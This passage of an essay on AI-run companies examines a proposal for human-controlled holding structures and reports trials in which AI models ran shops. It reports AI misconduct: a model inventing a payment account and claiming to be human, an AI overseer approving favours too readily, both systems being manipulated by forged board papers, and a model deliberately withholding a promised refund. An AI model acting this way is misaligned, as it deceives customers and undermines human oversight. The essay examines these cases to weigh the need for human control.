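Brensing, who founded a project on rights for AI, agrees with LoPucki that memberless companies would be dangerous, but wants to give AI more independence than LoPucki would. He proposes "structured cooperation" between humans and AI through two ordinary European companies. An AI system would run one company, which could sign contracts and own assets. The other, a holding company controlled by a human, would own the first and act as its director, with a veto and the power to shut it down.

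The articles of the lower company would ban certain activities, such as weapons work, and require quarterly public reports and yearly outside audits. A crime or a serious security breach would suspend the AI's authority at once. Half of the profits would stay in the company, and the other half would go to research, legal work and political campaigns on AI governance and possible legal personhood for AI. Brensing is developing a pilot in Cyprus, which allows companies to be directors, but has reported no results.

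Brensing writes that the holding company bears "ultimate legal liability". If it guaranteed the lower company's debts, the chair manufacturer could claim the missing $42,000 from it. But he also writes that creditors would reach the holding company by asking a court to "pierce the corporate veil", which means ignoring the separation between a company and its owner. Courts rarely do this, and an honest business failure would not normally be enough. Without a guarantee, the manufacturer would therefore probably get $8,000. Adding one would be easy and would make the proposal much more convincing.

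The plan also relies too heavily on the EU's AI Act. Brensing expects the lower company to count as a high-risk system because the AI makes its own decisions. But the Act's categories depend mainly on what a system is for, so an AI that sells chairs would probably fall outside them. Human oversight would then come only from the company's articles.

Despite these problems, the structure is better than a memberless LLC, because a human can always stop the AI and sell or close the business. It is also less novel than talk of legal personhood suggests, because it is legally a subsidiary that uses a lot of software.

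### How well does AI run a business?

The best-known trial began in spring 2025, when Anthropic let its Claude model run a small shop in its San Francisco office. Anthropic's report, *Project Vend* (2025), describes how the model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, found suppliers and answered customers. Workers from Andon Labs, a company that tests AI, filled the fridge. In about a month the shop's net worth fell from around $1,000 to under $800.

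Claudius found unusual products quickly but was poor at making money. It turned down $100 for a pack of soft drinks worth about $15, sold metal cubes for less than they cost, and told customers to send payments to an account it had made up. It also offered a discount to staff, who were nearly all of its customers. For a day or so it claimed to be a person who would deliver orders in a blue blazer and red tie. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business.

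In the second phase, reported that December, Anthropic used newer models and gave them better tools for tracking costs and customers. The business expanded to New York and London, and its loss-making weeks largely ended. Anthropic also added an AI chief executive, Seymour Cash, to keep Claudius under control, but supervision by a similar AI system was evidently a weak check. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Seymour approved Claudius's requests for refunds, credit and similar favours about eight times as often as it refused them.

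Humans still had to keep the business out of legal trouble. Claudius and Seymour were ready to agree a price in advance for a large delivery of onions, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also offered someone a security job at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A supervisor who checked only the profits would have missed both mistakes, because neither would have looked odd in the accounts.

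In *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025), Joanna Stern describes how journalists at the *Wall Street Journal* persuaded Claudius to give its stock away, and how it bought a PlayStation and a live fish. When Seymour tried to restore order, a reporter produced forged board papers suspending Seymour's authority, and both systems accepted them. The shop ended more than $1,000 in debt. In an ordinary company, a director could have said within minutes that the board had never held that meeting, but a memberless company has nobody who could do so.

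AI has become much more capable since these trials, so the losses are a poor guide to what a current model would earn. In February 2026 Andon Labs tested Claude Opus 4.6 on a simulated vending business that began with $500. It finished the year with about $8,000 on average, well ahead of earlier models. But in one run it promised a customer a small refund and then deliberately withheld it. Andon Labs had told it to do whatever it took to maximise its bank balance, so different instructions might have prevented this. The founder of a memberless company would have to get the AI's instructions right before she left.
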